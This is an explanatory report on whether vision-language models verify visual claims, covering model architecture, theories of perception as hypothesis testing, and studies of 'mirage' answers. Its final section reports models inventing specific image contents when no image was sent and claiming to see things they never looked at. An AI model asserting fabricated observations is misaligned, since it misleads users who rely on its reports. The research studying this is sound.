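# Whether vision-language models verify visual claims before asserting them

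## How a model turns an image into words, and what a check would be

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Most VLMs combine a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, with an image encoder, a neural network that converts pictures into numbers. People use them to describe photographs, extract figures from invoices, answer questions about medical scans and operate software from screenshots. In a VLM's output, the sentence "the banana is yellow" reads the same whether the model derived it from the image or from general knowledge about bananas.

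A visual claim is a statement about what a particular image shows. Determining whether a model checks its visual claims before making them requires a description of how it produces them and a definition of checking that a model could fail to meet.

### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a banana on a plate and types "what colour is the banana?". *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline that most current VLMs follow, with variations. A vision encoder divides the photograph into M small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A projector, usually a small network, maps each patch vector to the length that the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. The language model receives the image and the question as one sequence, S = [V; X], where V is the image tokens and X is the text tokens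 (words or pieces of words). According to *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025), the model then treats image tokens as if they were text.

*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 576 image tokens as a typical size for one view of 336 by 336 pixels. The tokens form a 24 by 24 grid, so each covers a square 14 pixels wide, and a banana filling a tenth of the frame gets about 58 tokens. Designs differ. Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's family of openly released models, compresses each two-by-two block of encoder features into a single token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) by the Qwen Team, it also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision instead accesses the image through separate attention connections, without adding it to the token sequence.

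Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in the sequence. At each layer, a position computes a weight for every position it can access and takes in a weighted mix of their contents. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where the rows of Q and K are vectors that the network computes for each position and d is the length of those vectors. The softmax function turns the scores QKᵀ/√d into positive weights that add up to one. *STAR* (2025) points out that every patch in the encoder can attend to every other patch, while the language model applies a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

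Because of the mask, image tokens that come before the question cannot take in anything from it. A model of this design consults the image only when positions in the question or the answer attend back to the image tokens. Those tokens do not change as the model writes its answer, so a second look only rereads stored vectors, unless a tool crops or enlarges the original image and feeds in the result.

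The model generates text one token at a time. A forward pass, one run through all the layers, yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program selects one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. At step t, in the notation of *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026), the model distributes its attention over the system instructions, the image, the question and the t − 1 tokens it has already written. The answer "blue" may need only one pass, but a page of reasoning needs hundreds, and with each pass the image tokens share the attention with more of the model's own text.

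### What the training adjusts

Next-token training adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training data. For an image V, a question Q and an answer A, training minimises the average of −log p(A | Q, V), which is small when the model gives the recorded answer a high probability. The Qwen Team first trained only the layer connecting the encoder to the language model, on about 67 billion tokens of mostly captions and text recognition. They then trained all parts together on about a trillion tokens of image data and plain text.

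Visual question answering (VQA) supplies much of the rest. Each VQA example has an image, a question and a reference answer. These examples are used for both training and testing, and benchmarks measure how often the model's answer matches the reference.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. For one part of this stage, the Qwen Team chose mathematics, puzzles and object location because a rule or code can determine whether a solution is correct. When only the final answer is scored, a correct "yellow" gets the same reward however the model arrived at it.

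Many developers release two variants of a model. The instruct variant is trained on direct responses to instructions, and the thinking variant is trained on examples in which long written reasoning comes before the answer. The thinking variant usually scores higher on mathematics and science problems, but not on every visual test. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the 32-billion-parameter instruct model slightly outscored its thinking counterpart on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of general visual questions.

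### Three conditions for a check

A model checks a visual claim if its answer depends on the relevant part of the image (dependence), it compares the claim with that part (comparison), and it would revise or withhold the claim if the two didn't match (consequence). This definition borrows from theories that treat perception as testing guesses. Because it concerns what the model would have done with a different image, one correct answer about one picture can't establish that the model checked.

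Dependence has a formal measure. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define the grounding of a model as

G = E[ KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ) ],

where V is the image that belongs with a question, V′ is another image drawn independently for the same question, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. G is zero exactly when changing the image never changes the answer probabilities. A model with G = 0 cannot be checking anything.

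A positive G is a weak result, however, because the wrong region of the image may have influenced the answer. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) tested CLIP, an older model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Given a picture of a banana together with black-and-white portraits, CLIP rated "black" above "yellow" as the colour of the banana, an answer that came from the portraits. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found that newer generative models often still said an object was present after it had been painted over, apparently because of the surrounding scene.

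A model's answer can depend on an image even if the model has not compared the question's claims with it. If a photograph of a red apple replaces the banana photograph and the question stays the same, a model that answers "red" has used the image, and even the right region of it, but has not compared the question's assumption that there is a banana with what the picture shows.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model checked its claim against the image. *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (2021) collected "memory colours", the colours in which people remember things, for 109 types of object. A banana can be green or brown, but its memory colour is yellow, and a model that always answered with the memory colour would score well on ordinary photographs of fruit. Confidence alone doesn't show whether the model checked either, because it can give "yellow" a high probability when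 the picture is clear or because bananas are usually yellow.

An explanation that mentions the image does not amount to a check either. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on questions about chest X-rays without giving it the images. The model still produced visual explanations comparable to the reference ones, and in some cases indistinguishable from them.

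### Hallucination and mirage

Two kinds of failure recur in this literature, and they violate the definition in different ways. Kogilathota and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean generated content that is inconsistent with the visual input. The best-known form is object hallucination, as when a model given the photograph of the banana describes a knife that is not on the plate. A model that calls a blue banana yellow has hallucinated an attribute.

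Asadi and colleagues use the word mirage for cases where a model describes an image it never received. For example, a user forgets to attach a photograph, and the model describes a ripe yellow banana on a wooden table without expressing doubt or mentioning that no image arrived. They distinguish this from hallucination using the term "epistemic frame", meaning the shared assumption about what evidence is available. A hallucination is a false detail within a sound frame, whereas in a mirage the model makes up the frame itself. By their definition, a reply that began "assuming it is an ordinary banana" would not count as a mirage, because it acknowledges the assumption.

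Ahmed and colleagues extend the term "mirage" to cover blank images and real images unrelated to the question. For unrelated images, their automatic judge, another AI model, counts any assertion about the absent subject as a mirage, such as "the banana is red" about a picture of an apple. It does not count answers that flag the problem or describe what the picture does show. Unrelated images are harder to judge than blank ones, even for people. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a wrong image from the same domain, compared with 13 of 140 with a blank image.

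A model that hallucinated a knife could check the plate in the photograph and correct itself. In a mirage, there is no photograph to check the claim against, so the only response consistent with the definition is to decline to answer.

### The blue banana

Suppose now that the photograph shows a blue banana but is otherwise ordinary, and that four imaginary models are asked "what colour is the banana?" The first reads the colour and answers "blue". The second answers "yellow" because bananas usually are. The third writes that it has looked closely at the image and sees a yellow banana, although the image had no influence on its answer. The fourth uses the image, detects the conflict between the blue in it and the usual yellow, and replies that it cannot tell the fruit's real colour from this photograph.

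Three changes to the input bring out the differences: editing one detail, removing the image, and swapping it for another.

| Model | Blue banana | Same photo, banana edited to yellow | No photo | Swapped for a red apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the colour | "Blue" | "Yellow" | Ideally reports that no photo arrived; may answer "yellow" | Reports no banana, or answers "red" |
| Answers from expectation | "Yellow" | "Yellow" | "Yellow" | "Yellow" |
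| Claims to have looked | "I can see it is yellow" | "I can see it is yellow" | "I can see it is yellow" | "I can see it is yellow" |
| Looks and declines | Declines | "Yellow" | Declines | Declines |

The edit changes the answer of the model that reads the colour, but not the answers of the expecting model and the claiming model. It also makes the declining model answer instead of refusing, which distinguishes it from those two models and from one that refuses every question. The blue photograph alone distinguishes the reading model from the declining model, because only the reading model gives an answer for it.

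Changing the image cannot distinguish the expecting model's colour answers from the claiming model's, because neither model uses the image. The models differ in what they assert about themselves, and removing the photograph exposes this difference because the claiming model still outputs "I can see".

Asking the colour of an ordinary yellow banana would not distinguish the four, because all of them would answer "yellow". Removing the image is also a limited test, because a model may read pictures well when it has them and still produce a mirage when it has none. Ordinary training examples seldom have a missing image. If the answer changes from "blue" with the photograph to "yellow" without it, the model used the photograph when it had one but failed to notice when it was missing. Changing the colour of the plate is a useful control. The answer about the banana should stay the same, and if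 it changes, it depends on the wrong part of the image.

The declining model meets all three conditions, since it withheld "yellow" because of a mismatch. But if the photograph is clear and the light is normal, its reply is a false abstention, a refusal to answer although the image supports an answer, so a genuine check can still end in an unhelpful reply. The reading model, by contrast, might not be checking at all. It might report whatever colour is in the banana's region without comparing any claim with it. To find out, the experimenter has to supply a claim, for instance by asking "is this banana yellow?" or by swapping in the apple, and see whether the model rejects it.

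Real models mostly pass the simple version of this test. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured everyday objects, such as a strawberry turned blue, and asked three open models for the colour of "this" object. Accuracy was 82 to 84 percent on 575 recoloured images and 82 to 87 percent on the same objects in their normal colours. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, ran a similar test on five models from three families, and recolouring lowered accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points. These results are good evidence that the models' answers depend on the image. But the test is easy, because the pictures came from a search for objects on white backgrounds and the question pointed directly at the edited attribute. The results don't show whether answers still follow the image when the object is small or when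 text in the prompt contradicts it.

### A check that leaves no trace in the text

The three conditions don't require the model to write anything down. During a single forward pass, the vectors at the end of the question go through dozens of layers, each of which can add image content and combine it with what earlier layers computed. Early layers could make "yellow" the leading candidate. Later layers could then bring in the banana's colour in the image, and the conflict could lower the probability of "yellow" before the first word appears, so the user would see only "blue".

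*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for parts of this account. The experiments blocked attention to the image tokens from chosen positions in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When the model had to give only a final answer, blocking attention from the question lowered accuracy, while blocking it from the answer produced no observed loss. This suggests that, for short answers, the model gets the image information it needs before it starts writing. However, Osaka and colleagues note that other pathways can compensate for a blocked one, so an unchanged score does not prove that the image went unused.

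Golovanevsky and colleagues converted the intermediate vectors at each layer into word probabilities. When the question about a recoloured picture was what colour the object usually is, the more probable answer often switched between the usual colour and the pictured colour in the later layers. When the question was about "this" object, the pictured colour was more probable by the middle layers and seldom fell behind afterwards. The model may be checking its expectation against the image, but it might equally be adding up weighted evidence for each colour, in which case a strong enough expectation would win even when the image plainly contradicts it. Varying the strength of the expectation while keeping the image fixed would help distinguish these possibilities.

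A model's internal states can also contain information about an error that the model goes on to make. Kogilathota and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal states of eight VLMs, recorded before the first output token, to predict whether the coming answer would contain a hallucination. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers that used states from the end of the question scored about 0.90 or higher for seven of the eight models. Part of that success may come from recognising types of question that models tend to get wrong. Whatever signal the classifiers picked up, it did not prevent the models from giving the hallucinated answers.

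Written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of whether a model checked the image. The model may compare its answer with the image internally before giving a single word, or write a paragraph about careful inspection without making any comparison. A model can also use the image as it reasons. For example, when Osaka and colleagues had the same model reason step by step, blocking its access to the image while it wrote did reduce accuracy. To find out whether a model looks again when it says it will, the experimenter has to change the picture at that moment. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) does this by swapping the image just as the text "let me check the image again" enters the model's reasoning. A model that rereads the image should then notice that its earlier description no longer fits.

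## Perception as the testing of conjectures

The definition of a check given above borrows from a theory of human vision. The theory holds that the light entering the eye is compatible with many scenes, so the visual system forms a conjecture about which one is there, then keeps, changes or drops it depending on what the eyes take in next. Versions of the theory go back to the nineteenth century, and later ones include mathematics for calculating how useful a look would be. Several objections to the theory are also relevant here because they describe a perceiver who uses an image without testing anything against it.

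### Helmholtz and unconscious inference

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz introduced the term "unconscious inference" in his treatise on physiological optics (1867). In *The Facts of Perception* (1878), he noted that light, an electric current and a blow on the eyeball all produce a sensation of light if they excite the optic nerve. He concluded that sensations, from which the inference has to start, are signs of things and not images of them. A sign need not resemble what it stands for, as long as the same object under the same conditions always produces the same sign.

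Signs of this kind are enough for people to learn regularities. If a berry forms a red pigment and sugar as it ripens, anyone who eats such berries will sense red and sweet together, and the next red berry will look sweet. Helmholtz described this as a syllogism. Past experience supplies the major premise (berries like this were sweet), the new sensation supplies the minor premise (here is one), and the person reaches the conclusion without stating either premise. He compared it to understanding a native language, which adults do instantly although they can't recall the examples that taught them the words.

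For Helmholtz, a perceptual conjecture remains untested until the observer moves. He regarded each movement that changes how objects appear as an experiment on whether the observer has understood their arrangement. A person who sees a scene lit by a single electric spark, too briefly to move their eyes, already gets a rich picture, but it becomes richer and much more precise when their gaze can wander.

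Helmholtz set two conditions for such an experiment to be fully convincing. The decision to move must not have the same physical causes as the events observed, and it must not produce the perception by purely mental means. Dreams violate the second condition because the dreamer's own mind produces the result it expects. For example, a dreamer may decide to push a boat off from the shore and then dream that the surroundings shift.

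### Popper, Gregory and the conjecture that comes first

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that observation never comes first, because it requires a question or a problem, and so some prior expectation about what would be relevant. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he recalled telling a group of physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. He later contrasted two pictures of the mind, a bucket that fills with sensations and a searchlight that someone has to aim.

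The psychologist Richard Gregory applied this view of science to vision. "Perceptions as Hypotheses" (1980), reprinted in Noë and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002), claims that perceptions are essentially like predictive hypotheses in science, that scientific procedure is a guide to how perception works, and that many illusions correspond to systematic errors in science. Gregory divided perception into three stages: signals, data and hypotheses. Signals are patterns of nerve activity, which a physicist could describe completely. Data are signals read according to a code, just as an operator reads dots and dashes as Morse. The brain builds hypotheses from data and stored knowledge.

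Much of Gregory's argument concerns the middle stage. An engineer can learn nothing about a circuit from a voltmeter reading of 5 without knowing where the probes are and how the meter is set. Gregory held that interpreting retinal signals requires the same sort of background knowledge, and that people overlook this because they usually recognize objects at once.

A hypothesis also goes beyond its data. In drawings that produce illusory contours, people see the edges of a shape that nobody drew. Gregory suggested that the visual system postulates a nearer object to explain unlikely gaps in the figure. He compared this with fitting a curve through scattered measurements, which can be done upwards from the points or downwards from a theory about which curve is likely. He warned that the downward procedure can preserve a false theory by distorting the data to fit it.

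### Prediction and comparison in a loop

The American psychologist Ulric Neisser described perception as a cycle in *Cognition and Reality* (1976). A schema, an organised expectation about what may be present, directs how a person moves their eyes, head and hands to explore a scene. The person picks up some of the information in the scene, this information modifies the schema, and the modified schema directs the next exploration. Someone looking for a friend at a station, for instance, scans faces at a certain height and ignores the luggage. In Neisser's account, the schema affects both which evidence the person gathers and how they interpret it.

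Alan Yuille and Daniel Kersten's *Vision as Bayesian Inference* (2006) discusses a more explicit procedure called analysis by synthesis. Simple features of an image, such as edges and patches of colour, suggest candidate objects. A generative model, which represents how objects produce images, then predicts what each candidate would look like, and the system compares the prediction with the actual image. For example, a few dark spots in foliage might suggest a face, but that candidate fails if the rest of the predicted face does not match the image. This version of the theory includes the comparison condition more plainly than any other.

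Predictive coding builds the comparison into a network. In the model that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, each level of a hierarchy sends a prediction down to the level below, and the lower level sends back the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and its own activity. With a single quantity to estimate, such as the brightness of a surface, the network adjusts its estimate r to make the following sum as small as possible:

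E = (x − g(r))²/σ² + (r − r₀)²/τ².

Here x is the incoming signal, g(r) is the signal predicted from the estimate r, and r₀ is the expected value, supplied by the level above. The variances σ² and τ² measure how unreliable the signal and the expectation are. The first term penalises a mismatch with the signal, and the second penalises a departure from the expectation. Suppose g(r) is simply r, the expected brightness is 10 and the signal is 20. With equal variances, the best estimate is 15. If the signal's variance is nine times that of the expectation, the best estimate is 11, which reflects only a tenth of the difference between the signal and the expectation.

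Rao and Ballard trained their network on patches of natural photographs. Some of its error units then responded strongly to a short bar and weakly to a long one, as certain cells in the visual cortex do. They responded weakly to long bars because long edges are common in photographs, so the higher level predicts them and little error remains. Predictive coding can therefore reproduce a known property of the cortex, but other mechanisms can too, so the result does not prove that the cortex works this way. The usual VLM pipeline has no dedicated error units. If a VLM compares an expected colour with a pictured one, it must have learned to do so during training, using a general-purpose network.

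### A snake or a rope

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining an expectation with evidence. In odds form, for a hypothesis H and evidence e, it reads

P(H | e) / P(not H | e) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)].

The left side is the odds on H after the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

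A walker sees something long and coiled on a path at dusk. Nine in ten such objects on this path are ropes and the rest are snakes, so the prior odds of a snake are 1 to 9. The walker first glimpses a tapering, patterned shape, which is five times more likely if the object is a snake than if it is a rope. The odds become 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14, or about 0.36. The walker then moves to where the head would be and sees what looks like a head, which is 20 times more likely if the object is a snake. The odds become 100 to 9, a probability of about 0.92.

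A second look from the original spot adds far less evidence. A rope or a snake that looked tapering and patterned from there a moment ago will look the same now, so the likelihood ratio of the second look, given what the first one showed, is close to 1. Multiplying the odds by five again, to get 25 to 9 and a probability of 0.74, would therefore overstate the evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds, snake to rope | Probability of a snake |
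|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| First glimpse | 5 | 5 to 9 | 0.36 |
| Second look from the same spot | about 1 | about 5 to 9 | about 0.36 |
| Look at the head end instead | 20 | 100 to 9 | 0.92 |

Repeating the glimpse would help if the walker had carelessly missed a detail that was visible from there. Similarly, rereading its stored image tokens can help a VLM recover a detail it had not yet used, but not one that the encoder never recorded. Rereading also cannot independently confirm a detail that the model has already used.

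### Choosing where to look next

The same arithmetic can rank possible looks before anyone takes them. Let S be the unknown state, snake or rope. Its entropy H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p measures the walker's uncertainty in bits and is largest, at one bit, when the two are equally probable. The expected information gain of a look a is the current entropy minus the average entropy that will remain after it:

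IG(a) = H(S) − Σₒ P(o | a) H(S | o, a),

where o runs over the possible outcomes of the look.

Suppose that a look at the head end shows something like a head 80 percent of the time if the thing is a snake and 4 percent of the time if it is a rope, which gives the ratio of 20 used above. After the first glimpse, the walker's uncertainty is 0.94 bits. The look will show a head with probability 0.31, raising the probability of a snake to 0.92, or no head with probability 0.69, lowering it to 0.10. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.46 bits, so the expected gain is 0.48 bits. A second look from the same spot as the first glimpse has an expected gain of zero, because a snake and a rope would look the same from there.

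The average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.36. For any look, this average equals the probability before the look. A walker who follows Bayes' rule therefore can't expect a look to make the snake more probable on average, because any chance that it will is balanced by a chance that it will make the snake less probable. A look doesn't test a claim if the observer already knows that the result will favour it.

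Friston, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Perceptions as Hypotheses*, applied this reasoning to saccades, the rapid jumps the eyes make between points. They explored the idea that saccades are optimal experiments, which gather data to test beliefs about what caused the data. According to *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, the best saccade, like the best experiment, is the one expected to change beliefs the most. The observer also has to remember earlier looks, because planning the next saccade depends on previous evidence, according to *Working memory, attention, and salience in active inference*. Without that memory, the walker would keep counting the first glimpse as new evidence.

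People do approach this standard in at least one task, searching for a small oriented edge hidden in visual noise. *A dual foveal-peripheral visual processing model implements efficient saccade selection* describes earlier work in which human observers performed this task almost as well as an ideal Bayesian observer. The displays were very simple, with a fixed set of separate locations and a target known in advance. A kitchen or a street isn't limited in this way, so the result doesn't show that everyday looking is optimal. Zimmermann and Pomè (2026), in *Actions as perceptual experiments*, review separate evidence that errors left over from some 100,000 saccades a day recalibrate where people see things.

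### Severe tests, refutation and updating

A severe test of a claim is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. The look at the head end is a severe test of "this is a snake", because the claim would fail it 96 times in 100 if the object were a rope. The second look from the same spot is not a severe test, because a rope that looked like a snake the first time would almost certainly look like one again. The idea comes from Popper, who credited a theory only for surviving serious attempts to refute it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo later built an account of statistical evidence around the idea of severe testing.

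Severity measures how well a test catches false claims. A useful test must also accept most true claims, or a perceiver could meet the standard by rejecting everything. Looking at the head end misses a fifth of snakes, because the head may be under the coil. A walker who sees no head should therefore lower the probability of a snake to 0.10 and still step carefully.

Popper's refutation and Bayesian updating are different procedures, though people often conflate them. Refutation is deductive. If a hypothesis implies an observation that does not occur, then the hypothesis, or another assumption used to derive the prediction, is false. In Popper's view, passing a test does not make a hypothesis probable, and science should seek bold hypotheses that rule out a great deal rather than probable ones. Bayesian updating assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses and revises them with each observation.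 It eliminates a hypothesis only if that hypothesis gave zero probability to what was observed.

In his essay, Gregory sided completely with neither Popper nor Bayes. He used Popper's vocabulary, but held that hypotheses have predictive power and that observation can suggest and confirm them, though not with logical certainty. His view of confirmation was therefore closer to Bayes. He also denied that perceiving is simply accepting the most probable hypothesis, because people can see things they know to be impossible.

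This difference affects what counts as a check. A walker who looked only at places where a snake and a rope would look the same could follow Bayes' rule and never run a severe test. The rule specifies how much to revise a belief in light of evidence, but it does not require anyone to seek evidence that could overturn the belief. Choosing where to look by expected information gain adds that requirement, as does Popper's demand for severity. By that standard, the blue banana is a severe test of the answer "yellow", unlike an ordinary yellow one.

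### Gibson's objection

The American psychologist James Gibson rejected the problem that these conjectures were meant to solve. In "A Theory of Direct Visual Perception" (1972), which Noë and Thompson also reprint, he argued that seeing does not work by correcting or interpreting sensations. Light reflected from surfaces reaches every point in the air from all directions. Its pattern at each point, which he called the ambient optic array, has a structure that depends on the surfaces. He thought the observer only needs to pick up that structure.

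Gibson's account relies heavily on movement. When someone walks past a doorway, the frame hides part of the room beyond it, and stepping back brings that part into view again. An object that melts or dissolves doesn't reappear when the observer steps back. Gibson concluded that the light changes differently when an object is hidden than when it is destroyed, so the observer doesn't need to infer which has happened. He also cited a demonstration that he and his colleagues repeated every year at Cornell University, in which people wore plastic caps that diffused the light reaching their eyes. They sensed light but saw no objects. Gibson took this to show that perception requires structure in the light as well as stimulation of the eye.

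If Gibson was right, the uncertainty in the snake example results from limiting the walker to a glimpse. In 1981 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied, in Noë and Thompson's summary, that an animal's only contact with the scene is through the energy that stimulates its receptors, and that it has to construct anything else it perceives. *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, a later reply from Gregory's side, points out that no one can recognise from the structure of light that an object is a telephone, or that a plant is poisonous, without prior knowledge. It adds that Gibson generally denied the phenomena of illusion in order to maintain that perception needs no inference.

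These replies are strong on recognition but weaker on layout and the observer's own movement, where Gibson was most persuasive. They apply well to a VLM with one photograph, because it can't step sideways to see what the door frame hides, and a single flat image leaves size and distance ambiguous. But Gibson's account also describes a perceiver that gets things right without conjecturing. The reading model in the blue banana example may be such a perceiver, so evidence that a model sees well isn't yet evidence that it tests what it is told.

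### Whether "inference" is a metaphor

Another objection accepts that the brain processes signals but denies that it infers or hypothesises. Critics of Helmholtz said that an inference is a conscious act, so an unconscious inference is a contradiction in terms. Much of vision is also fast and involuntary, so it seems closer to a reflex, such as blinking at a puff of air, which requires no hypothesis.

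Helmholtz conceded part of this, calling the processes elementary and writing that they lack the critical certainty and refinement of scientific inference. Gregory also admitted that philosophers had not agreed on what a hypothesis is, and he called this a weakness in his position. He didn't require hypotheses to be sentences, since an equation or a fitted curve can also predict.

If perception tests hypotheses, its response should depend on both the stimulus and what the system takes the stimulus to represent, whereas a simple reflex responds to the same stimulus in the same way. Ambiguous figures are evidence for this dependence. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, seems to flip between two orientations while the drawing stays the same. A wire cube even appears to change shape when its depth reverses. Gregory also reported that a man blind from infancy, who gained sight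 through a corneal graft in his fifties, saw neither depth nor reversals in such drawings. This suggests that the effect depends on knowledge of cubes.

One patient is weak evidence, and a circuit with two stable states could also alternate between them without testing anything. Gregory answered that, for most ambiguous figures, changing the drawing makes little difference, while changing what it represents makes a large one. This supports a role for stored knowledge but does not establish that the visual system compares predictions with data. Whether to call the process "inference" matters less for an artificial system, because an experimenter can test whether the system meets the three conditions for a check without settling that question.

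### Illusions that persist after people know better

Helmholtz pointed out in 1867 that the sun still seems to sink behind a stationary horizon to people who know that the Earth turns. If perceptions were hypotheses, one might expect this one to disappear in people who have such good evidence against it.

Gregory built a wooden object that, from one position, looks like an impossible triangle, a closed figure whose corners could not fit together in space. From other positions, viewers can see that two of its ends do not meet, but the triangle looks impossible again when they return to the first position. Gregory explained that the visual system assumes that two ends which touch in the image are also at the same distance, and then constructs the object by rule from that assumption. Conceptual knowledge does not correct the perception. *The Medawar Lecture 2001 Knowledge for vision* (Gregory,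 2005) later attributed illusions more generally to inappropriate or misapplied knowledge.

This reply saves the theory by limiting it: perception may test hypotheses, but only against some of the evidence the person has. Many scientists who accept an inferential theory also hold that the perceiver's beliefs do not affect early vision. On this view, the "knowledge" in perception consists of built-in or learned assumptions, not what the person would say is true, so a mismatch with the person's beliefs does not change what the person sees.

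Evidence against a perception can affect what a person says even when it doesn't change what they see. Someone looking at the wooden object can report that it looks like a closed triangle and add that the ends don't really meet. The consequence condition therefore applies to what a perceiver asserts. A VLM's internal state might likewise continue to favour "yellow" after the model has found evidence of blue, and the model would pass as long as the evidence stopped it from asserting "yellow".

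### When expectation explains the evidence away

The hollow mask shows a more serious failure. The inside of a face mould looks like an ordinary face that sticks out. Gregory reported that people can't see it as hollow without full stereoscopic vision, and that the visual system rejects contrary evidence from texture and even some stereoscopic information to keep the more familiar interpretation.

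Bayes' rule can produce this outcome even when the arithmetic is correct. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a normal face and the information from the two eyes favours a hollow one by 50 to 1, the odds are still 20 to 1 for a normal face. This is a sensible general policy because nearly all faces are convex, but in this case the conclusion is false. Experiments described later examine how models balance such expectations against the image, and how that compares with the way people combine cues.

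The same thing can happen to a claim about colour. A model might start with odds of 999 to 1 that a banana is yellow rather than blue, then extract evidence from the picture that is 100 times more likely if the banana is blue. The probability of blue rises from 0.001 to about 0.09, but the model still answers "yellow". If the photograph is clear, the model may have given the evidence too little weight, since clearly blue pixels should favour blue by far more than 100 to 1. The question is about this particular banana, so the rarity of blue bananas matters only to the extent that the picture could have misled the model.

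*Embodied inference and spatial cognition* gives a more optimistic account, in which "the hypothesis prescribes its own verification" and survives repeated saccades only if it represents the world correctly. The hollow mask illusion counts against the claim about survival. A wrong hypothesis can survive if its rivals start with very low odds, if the eyes sample features that it and its rivals all predict, or if the perceiver treats each mismatch as noise. More looking helps only in the first case, and only if the new evidence is independent and gets its full weight.

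Popper recognised that anyone can rescue a hypothesis from a failed prediction by adding an assumption, such as that the instrument was faulty or the light was bad. He therefore asked scientists to state beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. The walker would follow this rule by deciding, before approaching the head end, that a frayed tip means rope.

Neither that rule nor Bayes' rule protects against error when the evidence itself comes from the expectation, as it does for Helmholtz's dreamer. A VLM can get into a similar position if it writes "I can see a yellow banana" from expectation alone and then treats that sentence as a report of what the picture showed. It is then using its expectation as evidence for the colour.

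## Answers given with no image, or with most of it removed

The most direct way to test whether a model treats its own expectation as evidence is to remove the image. Anything it still reports about the picture must come from the wording of the question, general knowledge or patterns it has learned about the test. Researchers have run versions of this test for almost a decade. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) trace it to Goyal and colleagues, who in 2017 rebuilt a VQA benchmark around pairs of images that share a question, because earlier models had exploited likely answers instead of using visual evidence. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues made the usual answers differ between the training and test questions. In 2023, *SugarCrepe* showed that text-only models could outscore the best VLMs on several tests of whether a model understands how the words of a caption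 fit together.

Those studies were about accuracy. In March 2026 Asadi and colleagues, at Stanford University, also asked whether models notice that the image is missing.

### Phantom-0

Phantom-0 is their set of 200 open-ended questions that refer to an image, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, circuit diagrams, birds, licence plates and crowds. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers sent each question as plain text, with no image and no further instructions. If a question could be mistaken for a general-knowledge question, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image.

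GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither. Every model tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average rate above 60 percent. A lesson plan from the University of Virginia lists rates of 90.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81 percent for GPT-5.1. Those figures are second-hand, and the lesson plan misdescribes another part of the study.

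The scoring rule is looser than the definition of a mirage, which requires a description of something visual. A reply that explained fractures in general, without describing an X-ray or mentioning a missing one, would count towards the rate. The rule can also miss mirages, because an invented description containing "possibly" might count as uncertain. These errors probably don't explain rates this high, but they make small differences between models hard to interpret, as does the size of the test. Ten questions can't reliably distinguish a category with a true rate of 60 percent from one with 80 percent.

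The invented details were often so specific that a reader who saw only one answer would have no reason to doubt it. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each correctly describing the microscopic features of the tissue it named. When three models were asked about the same nonexistent astronomical picture, one named Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon.

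Ahmed and colleagues found similar behaviour when they gave ten base models blank or unrelated images, measuring mirage rates between 45 and 88 percent before any corrective training. Not all published "mirage rates" are comparable. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which proposes a filter to run before the model answers, reports the rate as a share of all requests, including the quarter that have a proper image. A system that answered every request would score 75 percent, not 100.

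### The effect of the prompt

Mirages became more frequent when Asadi and colleagues gave the models a common instruction, to base their statements on the visual evidence in the data. Most of the models then produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The instruction calls for the caution that the models lacked, but it also implies that there is something to look at. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt also raised the rates.

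The main experiment used each company's API. In the ordinary chat products, the models detected the missing image more often, until the researchers added the line about attachments. The rates therefore apply better to automated systems, where software can drop a file and still send a prompt that mentions it, than to chats where a person forgets to attach a photograph.

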